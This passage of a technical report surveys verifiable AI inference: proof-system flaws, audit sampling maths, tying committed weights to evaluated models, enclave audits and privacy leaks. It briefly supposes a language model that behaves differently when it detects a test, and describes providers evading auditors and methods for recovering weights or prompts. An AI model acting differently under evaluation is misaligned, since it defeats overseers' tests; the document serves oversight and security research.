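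OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports this mistake in six systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. The researchers could use it to prove false statements, including a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom, a proof-system company, found the same kind of error in two verifiers for another system, Stwo. Its AI auditor forged a proof of a wrong multiplication, and the unmodified verifiers accepted it.

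Formal verification doesn't catch errors in parts that nobody verified. *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)* (Singh, 2026) describes three bugs in the Fiat–Shamir code around a formally verified component. One of them let a prover reuse an old proof with a different public input. In an inference service, a bug like that could let a provider present the proof for one question as the proof for another. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in another system, which researchers had partly verified in Lean.

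A proof can also be valid when the program it describes is wrong. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives an example. Google had designed a quantum circuit for breaking a common type of encryption and wanted to prove how few resources it needed without publishing the circuit. Its proof showed that a checking program had run on the secret circuit and reported certain resource counts. Trail of Bits found errors in that program and built a circuit that the program reported as never using a resource-intensive operation, although the circuit used it about six million times.

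Google's verifier accepted the resulting proof, and nobody could have distinguished it from an honest one. Google has since corrected the program, and the flaw doesn't affect its scientific claims. In an inference proof, the description of the model's arithmetic does the same job as Google's checking program, so an error in that description could let a wrong answer pass with a valid proof.

Most of these systems prove that ordinary programs ran correctly, so the flaws aren't direct evidence about FlashProve. But they do show that a negligible theoretical error is weak evidence that new software is reliable.

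Better tools may narrow the gap. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translate production code from the programming language Rust into Lean, where AI systems write proofs that the code is correct. Lean checks each proof and rejects any that contain mistakes. Song's fast verifier may be suitable for this method because it is written in Rust, but FlashProve's is in C++ and would need a different translation tool.

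### False records and replayed answers

Signed records need no complicated proof software, but a provider can still sign a false one. *verifiable ai inference* (vrypan, 2026) compares signed AI outputs to signed software and website certificates, which people accept because they trust the signer. Signatures are enough for many purposes, but they can't detect cheating by the signer.

A provider can also skip nearly all the computation for an answer by reusing an old one. If a customer asks the same question twice, the request and output hashes in the first record also match the second exchange. The provider can't reuse the record if the customer supplies a nonce, or fresh random number, with each request.

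Suppose the request is 63 and Monday's nonce is 5. With the toy hash from the earlier examples, Monday's record contains $H(63,5) = 19$. On Tuesday the customer sends the same request with a nonce of 8 and expects $H(63,8) = 11$. If the provider sends Monday's record again, the customer sees 19 and rejects it.

But the provider can still copy Monday's answer into a new record and sign that. Preventing this requires the nonce to affect the computation. If the software derives the seed from the nonce, Tuesday's request uses different random numbers, so Monday's answer will almost certainly fail a check of the token choices unless it is very short. Somebody has to do that check by rerunning the model or verifying a proof. With greedy decoding, an honest run would give much the same answer both times, so copying the answer to an identical question does little harm.

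FlashProve-Next includes the customer's nonce in the statement it proves, which rules out replay without relying on samples. But the provider also contributes a nonce, so it could try several and keep the answer it likes best. Song excludes this from the guarantee. Trying several nonces doesn't save the provider money, because it has to generate each answer in full.

### How many audits are enough

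Suppose the provider cheats on a share $f$ of requests, an auditor checks a random share $a$, and each check detects a cheat with probability $d$. The chance of catching at least one cheat in $n$ requests is

$$1 - (1 - fad)^n$$

If the provider cheats on 1% of requests and the auditor checks 1%, the probability that a reliable check catches at least one cheat over 10,000 requests is $1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 63%. The auditor makes about 100 checks, and on average one falls on a cheated request. After 46,000 requests, the probability reaches about 99%.

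| Requests cheated | Requests checked | Cheats detected when checked | Chance of at least one catch in 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 100% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | 5% | 100% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 100% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 22% | 20% |
| One request | 1% | 100% | 1% |

Cheating stops being profitable when $adP > s$, where $s$ is what the provider saves on each cheated request, $P$ is the penalty for each one caught, $a$ is the fraction of requests audited, and $d$ is the probability that a check detects a cheat. If the provider saves one cent per request, the auditor checks 1% of requests, and each check has a 22% chance of detecting a cheat, a penalty of $4.55 is enough. Even weak checks can deter routine cost-cutting if the contract includes a modest fine.

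As another incentive, Anchuri and colleagues suggest that customers pay only for answers that pass a check. This works if customers check most answers. If they check 1%, the provider loses payment for one in a hundred dishonest answers but keeps the savings from cheating on all of them.

False alarms limit how severe the penalties can be. Karvonen and colleagues' stricter measure allows false alarms on up to 1% of honest batches. At that 1% rate, 100 checks of an honest provider would produce at least one false alarm about 63% of the time, the same as the chance of catching the cheat in the example. An auditor using a statistical method therefore needs to confirm a suspicious result with a longer test before imposing a fine. A full proof avoids this problem if the provider serves exactly the version of the model used in the proof.

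The arithmetic also holds only if the provider can't treat audited requests differently. Anchuri and colleagues mention "fairwashing", in which a provider uses a biased model for customers and an unbiased one for auditors. To prevent this, auditors should choose from real customer requests after the provider has committed to the answers. They also need a complete list of requests, because a provider could omit the ones it cheated on. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes collecting the evidence with network taps, devices that copy the traffic to and from the computers. Auditors would then sample from records that the system had committed to in advance.

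Random audits with fines are a poor defence when altering a single answer is very valuable to the provider. If altering one answer is worth $10,000 and the auditor checks 1% of requests, the penalty has to exceed $1 million to deter the provider, even if every check is reliable. The altered answer also has a 99% chance of escaping the audit. A customer who depends on individual answers needs the right to demand a full proof of any one of them.

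## What ties a committed model to the one advertised or evaluated?

A valid proof ties an answer to a commitment, but the customer also needs to know which model the commitment stands for. If a provider commits to a cheap model and sells it under the name of an expensive one, every proof will still pass.

### What a valid proof establishes

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, set out the claim behind a zero-knowledge proof of inference. Its public parts are the architecture $A$ (the number, type and size of the layers), the prompt $x$, the answer $y$ and the commitment $c$. The weights $W$ stay secret. The verifier accepts if

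$$\exists\, W \ \text{ such that } \ W \text{ opens } c \ \text{ and } \ A(W, x) = y$$

The proof shows that some set of weights matches the commitment $c$ and gives this answer to this prompt. Because the commitment is binding, every proof that uses $c$ is about the same weights. Gong and colleagues call the guarantee "commitment-relative" because it ties the answer to the commitment and not to any outside reference.

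In the random-path example, the substitute failed because the provider had committed to the genuine rules. If the provider had committed to the substitute's rules instead, 6 would be the correct value for D, F would be the correct answer, and every check would pass.

The claim doesn't include a product name, a test score or a training history. A proof therefore can't show that the model is good, that anyone has tested its safety, or that the company trained it as described. Gong and colleagues found that a company can even overstate its model's size and still produce valid proofs, because a proof doesn't measure how much computing went into an answer.

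Overstating a model's size matters most when a price or a regulation depends on that size. A customer who cares how well the model works needs test results for the committed weights, and those results are valid whatever the model's size.

If the advertised model is open, anyone can download its weights, compute a commitment to them and compare it with the provider's, as long as the provider reveals any salt it used. Customers of a closed model have to rely on someone with more access for this check.

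### An evaluator's signature and a public registry

Ticong advises customers to get the model commitment from a trusted party that vouches for it, not only from the service they are checking. An outside evaluator could vouch for it by testing the model and signing a statement that gives the commitment, the product's name, the date and the results.

The evaluator first has to confirm that it tested the committed model. If the provider hands over the weights, the evaluator can compute the commitment itself. If not, it can ask for a proof with each test answer. FlashProve would take about 78 minutes on one H100 to prove a test of 500 questions at 1,024 tokens each, which is roughly $4 of GPU time at $3 an hour. But the evaluator would have to test the integer version of the model, and tests in which a model works on a task for hours far exceed FlashProve's length limit.

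A provider could still show the evaluator one commitment and its customers another. A public registry would prevent this by listing the current commitment for each product, along with the evaluator's signature and results. The registry should be an append-only log, and it needs a way to record withdrawals, because an evaluator may later find a fault in a model it approved.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a much broader registry as part of a possible agreement between governments. Developers would give at least one independent body commitments to every saved version of a model and the training data behind it. They would also commit to the scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. A system would need approval before anyone deployed it, even inside the company. Auditors would sample records to check that only approved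 models and scaffolds were running.

### Proving the test score

An evaluator's signature asks customers to trust the evaluator's report of the results. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how a provider could prove the results instead. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without contacting the provider.)

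The provider runs its model $f$ on $N$ test questions $x_i$ with known answers $y_i$, proves each output, and publishes

$$\Big(\Pi,\ \ H(W),\ \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |y_i - f(x_i)|\Big)$$

Here $\Pi$ is a combined proof, $H(W)$ is a hash of the weights, and the last part is the average error. If each answer is 0 (no) or 1 (yes) and the model gets 40 of 500 questions wrong, the average error is 0.08. The proof shows that the model with hash $H(W)$ produced all 500 outputs and that the provider calculated the average correctly.

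Months later, a customer who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that weights with the same hash as the tested model's produce it. A successful proof shows only that the tested model can give that answer, which South and colleagues consider a small weakness if customers challenge enough varied requests.

The provider also has to choose how much to publish. Competitors can use the full set of outputs to train a copy of the model, but if the provider releases only the score, nobody can look for problems hidden by the average. Suppose a face-recognition model correctly identifies 882 of 900 light-skinned people and 68 of 100 dark-skinned people. A proof of the overall accuracy would show 95%, although the model fails on nearly a third of the dark-skinned group.

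In 2024 the method was practical only for tiny models. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove a single inference by a language model with 250,000 weights. FlashProve has largely solved this problem for short texts, but a proved score is still only as informative as the test, because a provider could train a model to do well on the chosen benchmarks and then serve that same model to everyone.

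South and colleagues also describe a "Volkswagen scenario", in which a vendor reports safety results for a fine-tuned model and then serves the version without fine-tuning. The hash exposes that swap. But Volkswagen's cars contained software that detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. A language model that behaved differently when it detected a test would have the same weights during tests and in normal use, so its proofs would pass.

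### Running the test in secure hardware

When the provider runs the test itself, it sees the questions and could train its next model on them. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) avoid this by running the test in an enclave, the protected part of a secure processor. The provider sends encrypted weights, the auditor sends encrypted questions and test code, and neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave publishes one overall result and an attestation that links the result to hashes of the model and the test.

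Their prototype used Amazon's Nitro system and a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. It was slow because it ran on ordinary processors:

| | Enclave, 4-bit model | Graphics card, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues think that protected graphics cards could cut the extra cost to about five times that of ordinary inference. Everyone would still have to trust the hardware maker, and the physical attacks on signing keys would also work on these cards. The parties could run the same audit on several makers' hardware and choose later which result to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the weights or the questions.

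The design also lets a provider test a quantised copy and serve the full model. An enclave makes the copy and signs a statement that it came from the original. That statement is true, but it doesn't show that the two versions would score the same. The two in the table differ by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU, although they also had different context sizes. A customer should ask for a score from the exact version they will use. The same applies when a provider tests a floating-point model and proves answers from an integer one.

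### From a test in March to a check in November

In a hypothetical case based on Schnabl and colleagues' design, a hospital uses a model sold as "Alder 2", and an evaluator's signature links the model's hash to the product name.

1. In March, an evaluator prepares 500 requests for dangerous medical advice. A regulator approves the test.
2. The evaluator and the provider check the enclave's attestation, then send it the encrypted test and the encrypted weights.
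3. The enclave hashes the test and the weights and runs the model, which refuses 490 of the requests. It signs a statement containing the two hashes and the score of 98%, and a public log stores the statement.
4. The evaluator adds a signed entry stating that this model hash belongs to Alder 2.
5. In November, the hospital sends Alder 2 a question. The enclave that serves the model fetches the March statement and hashes the weights the provider has loaded. It stops if the hashes differ.
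6. The enclave returns the answer with an attestation that links the model, the score, the question and the answer.
7. The hospital checks the chip maker's signature, the measurement of the enclave's software and both log entries. It also checks that the evaluator hasn't withdrawn its approval.

If the provider secretly fine-tuned the model in June, the model's hash would no longer match, and the enclave would not return any output in November.

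The provider could use a FlashProve proof in November instead of an enclave. But FlashProve's commitment differs from an ordinary hash of the weights, so a party with access to the weights, such as the enclave in March, would have to compute both values and sign a statement that they refer to the same model.

Either way, the hospital learns that the weights behind its answer refused 98% of one set of requests. Ticong points out that the model's accuracy, safety and suitability for a particular job need separate evaluation.

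### The rest of the product

Customers of a commercial service use more than a set of weights. In a blog post on verifiable inference, Kind treats the model's identity as one of four guarantees, alongside the integrity of the input, settings and output.

A safety test of the whole service also depends on parts that the provider can change without touching the main model:

| Part | What could change after the test | What the provider would need to commit to |
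|---|---|---|
| Hidden prompt | The provider removes an instruction to refuse certain requests | A salted hash of the prompt |
| Fine-tuned add-on | A small set of extra weights makes the model refuse less often | The add-on, or the combined model |
| Safety filter | The provider loosens the program that blocks harmful text, or turns it off | The filter's weights and its threshold for blocking |
| Router | More requests go to a cheaper model | The rule for choosing, and every model it can choose |
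| Updates | New weights replace the tested ones | A new commitment, with its own test results |

A proof against the original model's commitment should fail if an add-on changes the answer. This is a problem for honest providers that fine-tune a model for individual customers, because each customer's version needs a new commitment and probably a new test. If a provider turned off a safety filter, all proofs about the main model would still pass. A provider that uses a router could send every request to the cheapest model in the registry, and each proof would correctly identify an approved model.

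The evaluator can cover several parts by signing one commitment to all of them. With the toy hash from earlier examples, suppose the model commitment is 42, the hidden prompt's hash is 88 and the filter's hash is 23. The provider computes $H(42,88) = 13$ and then $H(13,23) = 30$, and the evaluator signs 30. If the provider later installs a filter whose hash is 24, the result is $H(13,24) = 61$, which the evaluator did not sign.

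The provider could still claim to use the approved filter while leaving it off. The customer needs evidence that the filter ran for each answer, either from attested software or from a second proof that covers the filter. Since FlashProve can't yet hide a system prompt, attested software is the more practical way to cover a whole closed service.

Updates are hard to manage because each one changes the commitment, and the old test results apply only to the previous version. Automated tests would help because they could be rerun after each update. At the speed and price of Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, rerunning a 100,000-token test on an 8-billion-weight model would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80. Tests that need human experts can't keep up with weekly updates, so the evaluator could instead give its approval an expiry date or limit it to one exact version.

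### Who wants the link, and why

Anthropic has made the most specific pledge to develop this technology. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, it publicly promised a prototype that would sign a model's outputs so that others could attribute them to a specific set of weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported on 19 October 2026 that the company had built a prototype that runs on production inference. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare, harmless fault.

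Anthropic also renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it decided that the old name suggested too narrow a method. The project's aim, protecting the integrity of the token stream, is mainly an internal security goal, and the prototype doesn't by itself give customers anything to check.

Proof of which model is running would show an auditor or user whether earlier evaluations still apply, according to the report of the AViD workshop, which FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted on 17 May 2026. One speaker, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, discussed audits in which developers keep their models private and auditors keep their tests private, as in Schnabl and colleagues' design.

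Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) describes uses beyond checking a supplier. A software developer could prove that an advanced security model had reviewed its code, and a company could show that a particular AI system had approved its business plan. These uses depend heavily on tying the committed model to the advertised one, because a review by an unknown model is worth little. vrypan suggests that an independent auditor could run the AI system and sign the result, along with the system's version, settings and input. This requires trust in the auditor but no complicated proof.

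Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help governments check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Infobae gives the example of a company that promises to use some of its computers for serving models but secretly trains new ones on them. A proof of one answer wouldn't show whether a company had done this, because the regulator would need to account for all the work the computers did.

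### Whether any law or standard asks for it

The law does not yet appear to require model commitments. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company can do this without identifying the weights behind an answer. South and colleagues noted in 2024 that the EU's AI Act requires providers to share technical details about their models, but they expected the requirement to be very hard to enforce.

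Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would count the malicious, unauthorised modification of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. Investigators could detect such a change by checking the weights against a published commitment. Anthropic also plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can give independent evaluators deeper access and protect their independence. Evaluators with access to the weights could compute the commitment themselves.

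The AIR receipt format, which requires a model hash, is still a proposal, and vrypan wrote in July 2026 that there was no standard way to prove which AI system had produced an output. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that AI companies' voluntary promises need to be backed by enforceable standards and independent oversight.

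### How to test the link

A convincing trial would use a live commercial service with a registered commitment and published safety scores. After the evaluation, an independent team would secretly change the weights, hidden prompt, add-ons, filter and router at different times. Customers would run only their normal checks, and the researchers would record which changes the customers noticed. An evaluator would also repeat the original test on the live service to see whether the scores held.

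Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned facility that could host such a trial. It would sit inside a government-funded research institute and handle live workloads. The institute would control the attacks, Lucid would not see the test plan in advance, and the partners would publish negative results too. Lucid's example claim is that a group of computers ran only inference, so the trial would have to add claims about which model ran and which safeguards were on. If customers caught every change of weights but missed a disabled filter, they could rely on the registry to identify the model, but the provider shouldn't use it to support an advertised safety score for the service.

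## What do digests, openings and proofs reveal?

Evidence about an inference can expose the secrets of three parties. The provider wants to protect its weights, architecture and hidden prompts. The customer may not want an auditor to read their question. Other customers whose requests ran on the same machines can also lose privacy, even though they have no part in the dispute.

| Party | Secrets | How they can leak |
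|---|---|---|
| Provider | Weights, architecture, hidden prompts | Random openings, repeated proofs, guessable hashes, known seeds, failed proofs |
| Customer | Question and answer | Guessable hashes, activation digests, packet sizes |
| Other customers | Their questions, and how many they send | Shared proofs, the time a proof takes, request counters |

Signed records add a further risk, since auditors can sometimes link two showings of the same record.

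### Random openings give away weights

The random-path protocol reveals actual model weights every time someone uses it. The verifier needs all of a neuron's incoming weights to check it, so the provider discloses them. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol is therefore not zero-knowledge.

Each path exposes one row of weights in every layer. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons and a path is equally likely to pass through any of them. When $j$ rows are still hidden, the next path exposes one of them with probability $j/4{,}096$, so the verifier waits $4{,}096/j$ paths on average for a new row. Adding up the waits gives the expected number of paths that exposes every row:

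$$4{,}096\left(\frac{1}{4{,}096} + \dots + \frac{1}{2} + 1\right) \approx 4{,}096 \times 8.895 \approx 36{,}400$$

Most rows leak much sooner. About 2,840 paths expose half the rows, and about 18,900 expose 99%. If auditors check 1,000 answers a day with one path each, they will probably have the whole layer in five or six weeks.

The provider can't avoid this by adjusting the number of paths. After $k$ paths, the expected share of the layer's rows exposed is $1 - (1 - 1/4{,}096)^k$, which is also the chance of catching a single altered neuron there. A verifier who wants a 99% chance of catching that change in one answer has to see about 99% of the layer's weights.

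The opened activations make matters worse, because a verifier can use them to calculate weights that the provider never opened. In the small network from the random-path example, suppose a verifier sends three requests and every path goes through G and E. The provider opens the weights of E but never those of D. To check G, however, it has to open the value of D, and to check E it has to open A, B and C:

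| Inputs | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 and 1 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 20 |

If D's three weights are $a$, $b$ and $c$, the table gives three equations:

$$3a + b + 2c = 3, \qquad 4a + 3b + c = 9, \qquad 6a + 7b = 20$$

The only solution is $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $c = -1$, which is the committed rule for D.

The same method works on a layer with 4,096 inputs. Each path opens all the activations that enter and leave a matrix product, so it gives one equation per row of weights. About 4,096 sufficiently varied paths would be enough to solve for the whole matrix, roughly a ninth of the number needed to see every row directly. Rounding would make the recovered weights approximate, and a step that replaces negative numbers with zero would hide some of the equations. Even so, a provider with a closed model should not let the public use this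 protocol.

The provider could send openings only to an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement, or it could keep them secret and prove in zero knowledge that they pass the checks. Anchuri and colleagues expect a zero-knowledge version of their protocol to still perform much better than current full proofs.

Song's FlashProve-Next opens its Merkle tree inside a zero-knowledge proof, because ordinary openings would show which activations the proof checked and which earlier words the model attended to. So far, this secrecy has removed most of the speed that made random openings attractive. Even the faster version of FlashProve-Next takes several minutes for a model with 0.6 billion weights, while Anchuri and colleagues' provider needs only milliseconds for a much larger one.

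### Repeated proofs use up a commitment

A full proof can also leak weights if it opens the same commitment too often. *Sable* isn't zero-knowledge, and the way it encodes the weights determines its limit on openings.

Sable extends each column of about 8.4 million weights to 16.8 million encoded values, and any half of these are enough to recover the column. It stores them in groups of four, which makes $2^{22}$ groups, and each proof opens 153 groups at random. After $T$ proofs, someone who has kept them all holds an expected share of

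$$1 - e^{-153T/2^{22}}$$

This reaches one half when $T = 2^{22} \ln 2 / 153$, or about 19,000. A provider that published 1,000 proofs a day would reveal its weights in about 19 days. This doesn't matter for open models.

Adding random values to the encoding delays the leak. Suppose the secret weights are 3, 5 and 9. The polynomial $x^2 + x + 3$ encodes them, and a verifier who sees three other points on it, such as 15, 23 and 33, can work out all three weights. If the provider adds two random values to the list, the verifier needs five points to determine the polynomial. When the arithmetic uses remainders, two openings at points other than the weights reveal nothing, because every possible set of weights fits them. A third opening rules out some sets, so the provider has to stop after two and make a new commitment.

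This is why FlashProve's commitment can be used for only a limited number of batches. *Sable* gives the maximum as 688,127. At 24 requests per batch, that is 16.5 million requests, which matches the figure of about 16 million that Anthropic reports. But a provider that proved disputed answers one at a time would reach the limit after 688,127 answers.

Renewing the commitment takes only about 39 minutes of computing, so the limit is mainly an administrative problem. A service that proved a million answers a day in full batches would need a new commitment about every 16 days. Customers would have to download each new commitment, and an evaluator would have to confirm that it refers to the same weights as before. The provider also needs an accurate count of proofs across all its machines, because nobody outside would notice if it went over the limit.

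Song points out that adding fresh random numbers to each proof doesn't solve the problem, because the verifier still has to read the same stored values. In FlashProve-Next, the verifier sees which positions the proof opened, but the values stay hidden inside the proof, so one commitment can support any number of proofs.

This approach needs about 32 bytes of storage per weight for the encoded weights, or 64 with the data for the rounding bounds. A model with 400 billion weights would therefore need 12.8 or 25.6 terabytes, compared with 200 gigabytes for the weights themselves at 4 bits each. The provider also has to prove once that it formed the commitment correctly, which took about an hour on a gaming graphics card for a model with 0.6 billion weights.

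Even a well-designed zero-knowledge system can leak information if the provider reuses the random numbers that hide the secret values in its messages. Suppose two proofs hide the values 39 and 51 by adding the same random number to each. Subtracting one message from the other reveals that the values differ by 12. A server restored from a backup could reuse old random numbers, so Song requires the provider to erase them after each proof and never restore them.

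### Hashes that someone can guess

An unsalted hash reveals a secret to anyone who can list the possibilities, which can hurt customers as well as providers. Suppose an auditor receives a signed record with an unsalted hash of a customer's request and suspects that the request was "Is [medicine] safe during pregnancy?" The auditor can hash the question with each of 20,000 medicine names in well under a second and see which one matches.

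The toy hash $H(a,b)$ from the earlier examples shows how a salt prevents this. Suppose the hidden prompt is 88 and an attacker has narrowed the possibilities to four. The provider publishes $H(88,0) = 87$ if it uses 0 in place of a salt, and $H(88,71) = 66$ if it uses the salt 71.

| Possible prompt | Hash without a salt | Salt that would give 66 |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81 | 94 |
| 67 | 33 | 76 |
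| 88 | 87 | 71 |
| 93 | 71 | 65 |

Without a salt, only one of the four prompts gives 87. With a secret salt, any of the four could have produced 66, so the attacker learns nothing about which one was used. A real salt has 128 or 256 random bits, which gives far too many possible values to try. Song notes that a thief who steals the salts can go back to testing guesses.

FlashProve-Next fills the unused places in its Merkle tree with fixed entries. On their own, these would give every empty answer the same root, which an observer could recognise. Song therefore adds a separate random salt at the root.

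Weights are harder to guess than prompts, but an attacker can still guess small groups of them. If a provider stores weights in 2 bits each and hashes them in groups of 16, each group has $4^{16}$ possible values, or about 4.3 billion. At a billion hashes a second, an attacker would find the right one in less than five seconds. A row of 4,096 such weights has far too many possible values to try.

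An attacker can still test a specific guess about a long row. Someone who suspects a closed model is a modified copy of an open one could hash each row of the open model and compare the results with the provider's unsalted hashes. Any match would reveal a row the provider left unchanged.

Proof systems often hide weights with a random blinding value instead of a salted hash, because this makes it easier to prove facts about the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses one such method, Pedersen commitments, to prove how well a committed model scores on text that an auditor chooses.

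In a toy Pedersen commitment, the provider hides a weight $w$ with a blinding value $r$, both between 0 and 10, by computing the remainder when $2^w \times 3^r$ is divided by 23. If $w = 5$ and there is no blinding, the result is 9, and an attacker who tries all eleven weights finds that only 5 fits. With $r = 4$ the result is 16, but a weight of 7 with $r = 1$ also gives 16. Each of the eleven weights gives 16 with exactly one value of $r$, so trying them all no longer identifies $w$. Real systems use such large numbers that the provider can't find these alternatives, so the commitment still binds it to the original weight.

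### What an outsider can read from a TOPLOC digest

TOPLOC uses neither a salt nor a secret key. Its digest contains a modulus and the coefficients of a polynomial, so anyone who has the digest can evaluate the polynomial. But an outsider doesn't know which of the results are real activations.

The toy digest from earlier used the polynomial $5x^2 + x + 15$ and the modulus 16. An outsider can evaluate the polynomial at all 16 possible remainders. The results include the genuine activations 9, 14 and 3, along with 13 meaningless values.

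A full digest hides its activations less well than this suggests, because the selected activations are all large. Suppose the modulus is about 65,000 and the outsider knows that the selected activations have sizes between 16 and 64. Only one in 128 16-bit values falls in that range. If the outsider evaluated the polynomial at every remainder, about 507 false values would fall in the range along with the 128 genuine ones, so about one in five would be genuine. Each remainder also matches only about two of the 131,072 possible positions.

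Comparing many digests would probably narrow the list further, since some positions in a model's hidden state hold large values whatever the text, while the false values are scattered at random. This might be enough to recognise which model made a digest, but it wouldn't reveal the model's weights.

Someone who has the weights can learn much more. In Ong and colleagues' tests, comparing exponents clearly separated honest runs from runs with a changed prompt. An attacker can use the same comparison to test guesses about a customer's prompt, with one pass through the model for each guess. Ong and colleagues also saved a set of activations for the prompt, and a digest of those would let an attacker test guesses without knowing the model's answer. If the model's weights are public, anyone who obtains the digest could try this.

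An attacker with the weights and complete hidden states could recover the text one token at a time, because the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The attacker can try every token in the vocabulary in the first position, keep the one whose hidden state matches, and then do the same for the next position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this takes at most 128,000 attempts per position, which is manageable.

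A digest contains much less information than complete hidden states because it uses an average of four activations per token instead of 4,096. But it still has 2,064 bits for every 32 tokens, and identifying 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes only about 544 bits. This doesn't prove that someone could recover the text from a digest, because rounding makes the activations less precise, and those that are large in every text reveal little about any particular one. TOPLOC's experiments measured how well digests detect changes, not how much text someone could recover. Until somebody tests this, providers should treat digests of private conversations as confidential.

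A small leak about every token can be serious, as an attack on encrypted chats shows, though it didn't involve proofs or digests. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes how an eavesdropper measures the size of each packet as an answer arrives. In one example, a 95-byte packet carried the four letters "Port" and the next, at 93 bytes, carried "ug". In ideal conditions, researchers at Ben-Gurion University used language models to reconstruct 29% of an assistant's responses and identify the topic of 55% from such lengths alone. Padding the packets to hide the lengths prevents this.

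### Learning about the model from its outputs

The model computes its logits by multiplying the last hidden state by a matrix of weights. If outsiders had the complete hidden states and logits for 4,096 different positions, they could solve for the whole matrix, just as the verifier solved for D's weights. A TOPLOC digest gives them only about four of the 4,096 hidden values per position, so they don't have the complete hidden states they would need for this calculation.

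Logits can reveal the model's width even if the hidden states stay private. If every set of 128,000 logits comes from 4,096 hidden values, at most 4,096 sets can be linearly independent, however many an outsider collects. Counting the independent sets therefore gives the width. Commercial providers have good reason to withhold full logits, and an auditing method should not force providers to publish them.

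Publishing the random numbers used to draw tokens also leaks information about the logits, though less obviously. In the Token-DiFR example, the logits were 2.0 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog", and the random numbers were −0.3 and 0.9, so the software chose "dog". Someone who knows the random numbers but not the logits can tell that the logit for "cat" leads by less than 1.2, because otherwise "cat" would have won. If another draw uses 0.4 for "cat" and 1.1 for "dog", "cat" wins, so its lead must be more than 0.7. After two draws, the outsider knows that the lead, which is actually 1.0, is between 0.7 and 1.2.

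A customer can also estimate a model's probabilities by asking the same question many times, and this is much quicker if the customer knows the random numbers used in sampling. Karvonen and colleagues recommend letting customers set the seed, which makes checking easier and is harmless for open models. In Song's scheme, the provider keeps the sampling key secret and adds a fresh random number to every request, so that customers can't measure the logits by reusing their own nonce. A provider of a closed model that wants to protect its logits should follow Song's approach and prove in zero knowledge that it used the key correctly.

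### What a zero-knowledge proof leaves public

A zero-knowledge proof hides the secret data behind a statement, but everyone can read the statement itself. According to Infobae, FlashProve hides only the weights and leaves the architecture public. A competitor can therefore see how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how its experts are arranged. Some providers consider these details trade secrets.

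Earlier proof systems for image models have the same weakness. They hide a convolutional network's parameters but reveal its entire architecture, including the number and order of its layers, according to *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Guo and colleagues began work on proofs that also hide the architecture, focusing on convolutional networks rather than language models.

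FlashProve-Next tries to hide the architecture of language models by publishing only upper limits on their size. Every proof has the same number of checks and the same length, whatever the model. For example, the newer version's proofs for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B are both 8 MiB, although the second model has several times as many weights. The system can't yet hide which broad type of architecture a provider uses.

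The result a provider proves can also be sensitive. In zkLLMPoT, an auditor can ask for a model's loss on a single text, a measure of how badly the model predicts that text. An unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. The proof hides the weights, but the auditor still learns something about the private training data because the loss is part of the statement being proved. Proving only that a score falls within an accepted range would reveal less.

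Most of these systems do little to protect the customer's privacy. A FlashProve verifier needs both the question and the answer, so a customer who takes a dispute to an auditor has to show the auditor the conversation. The provider sees it too. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that lets a client, such as a smartphone, have a server run an open model without revealing the query to the server, and then verify the result. The protocol doesn't cover closed models, whose owners also have weights to hide.

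### Timing and shared batches

The time a prover takes can depend on secret data. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that measuring FlashProve's proving time could leak information about the weights, and the company did not address this problem in the current version. A likely cause is that different texts use different experts, which may change how much data the prover has to move and process.

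Proving times can also reveal how many requests other customers are making. If a customer's FlashProve proof arrives after 221 seconds, the customer can work out from the published speeds that about 23 other requests were in the batch. The provider can prevent this by releasing proofs on a fixed schedule instead of as soon as they are ready.

A request counter would leak the same kind of information. If a customer receives number 10,000 at nine o'clock and number 60,000 at ten, about 50,000 other requests arrived in between. FlashProve-Next avoids this by giving each request a random number. Song's timing argument covers when proofs arrive, but it holds only if the software recording the activations doesn't slow the answer in a way that depends on secrets.

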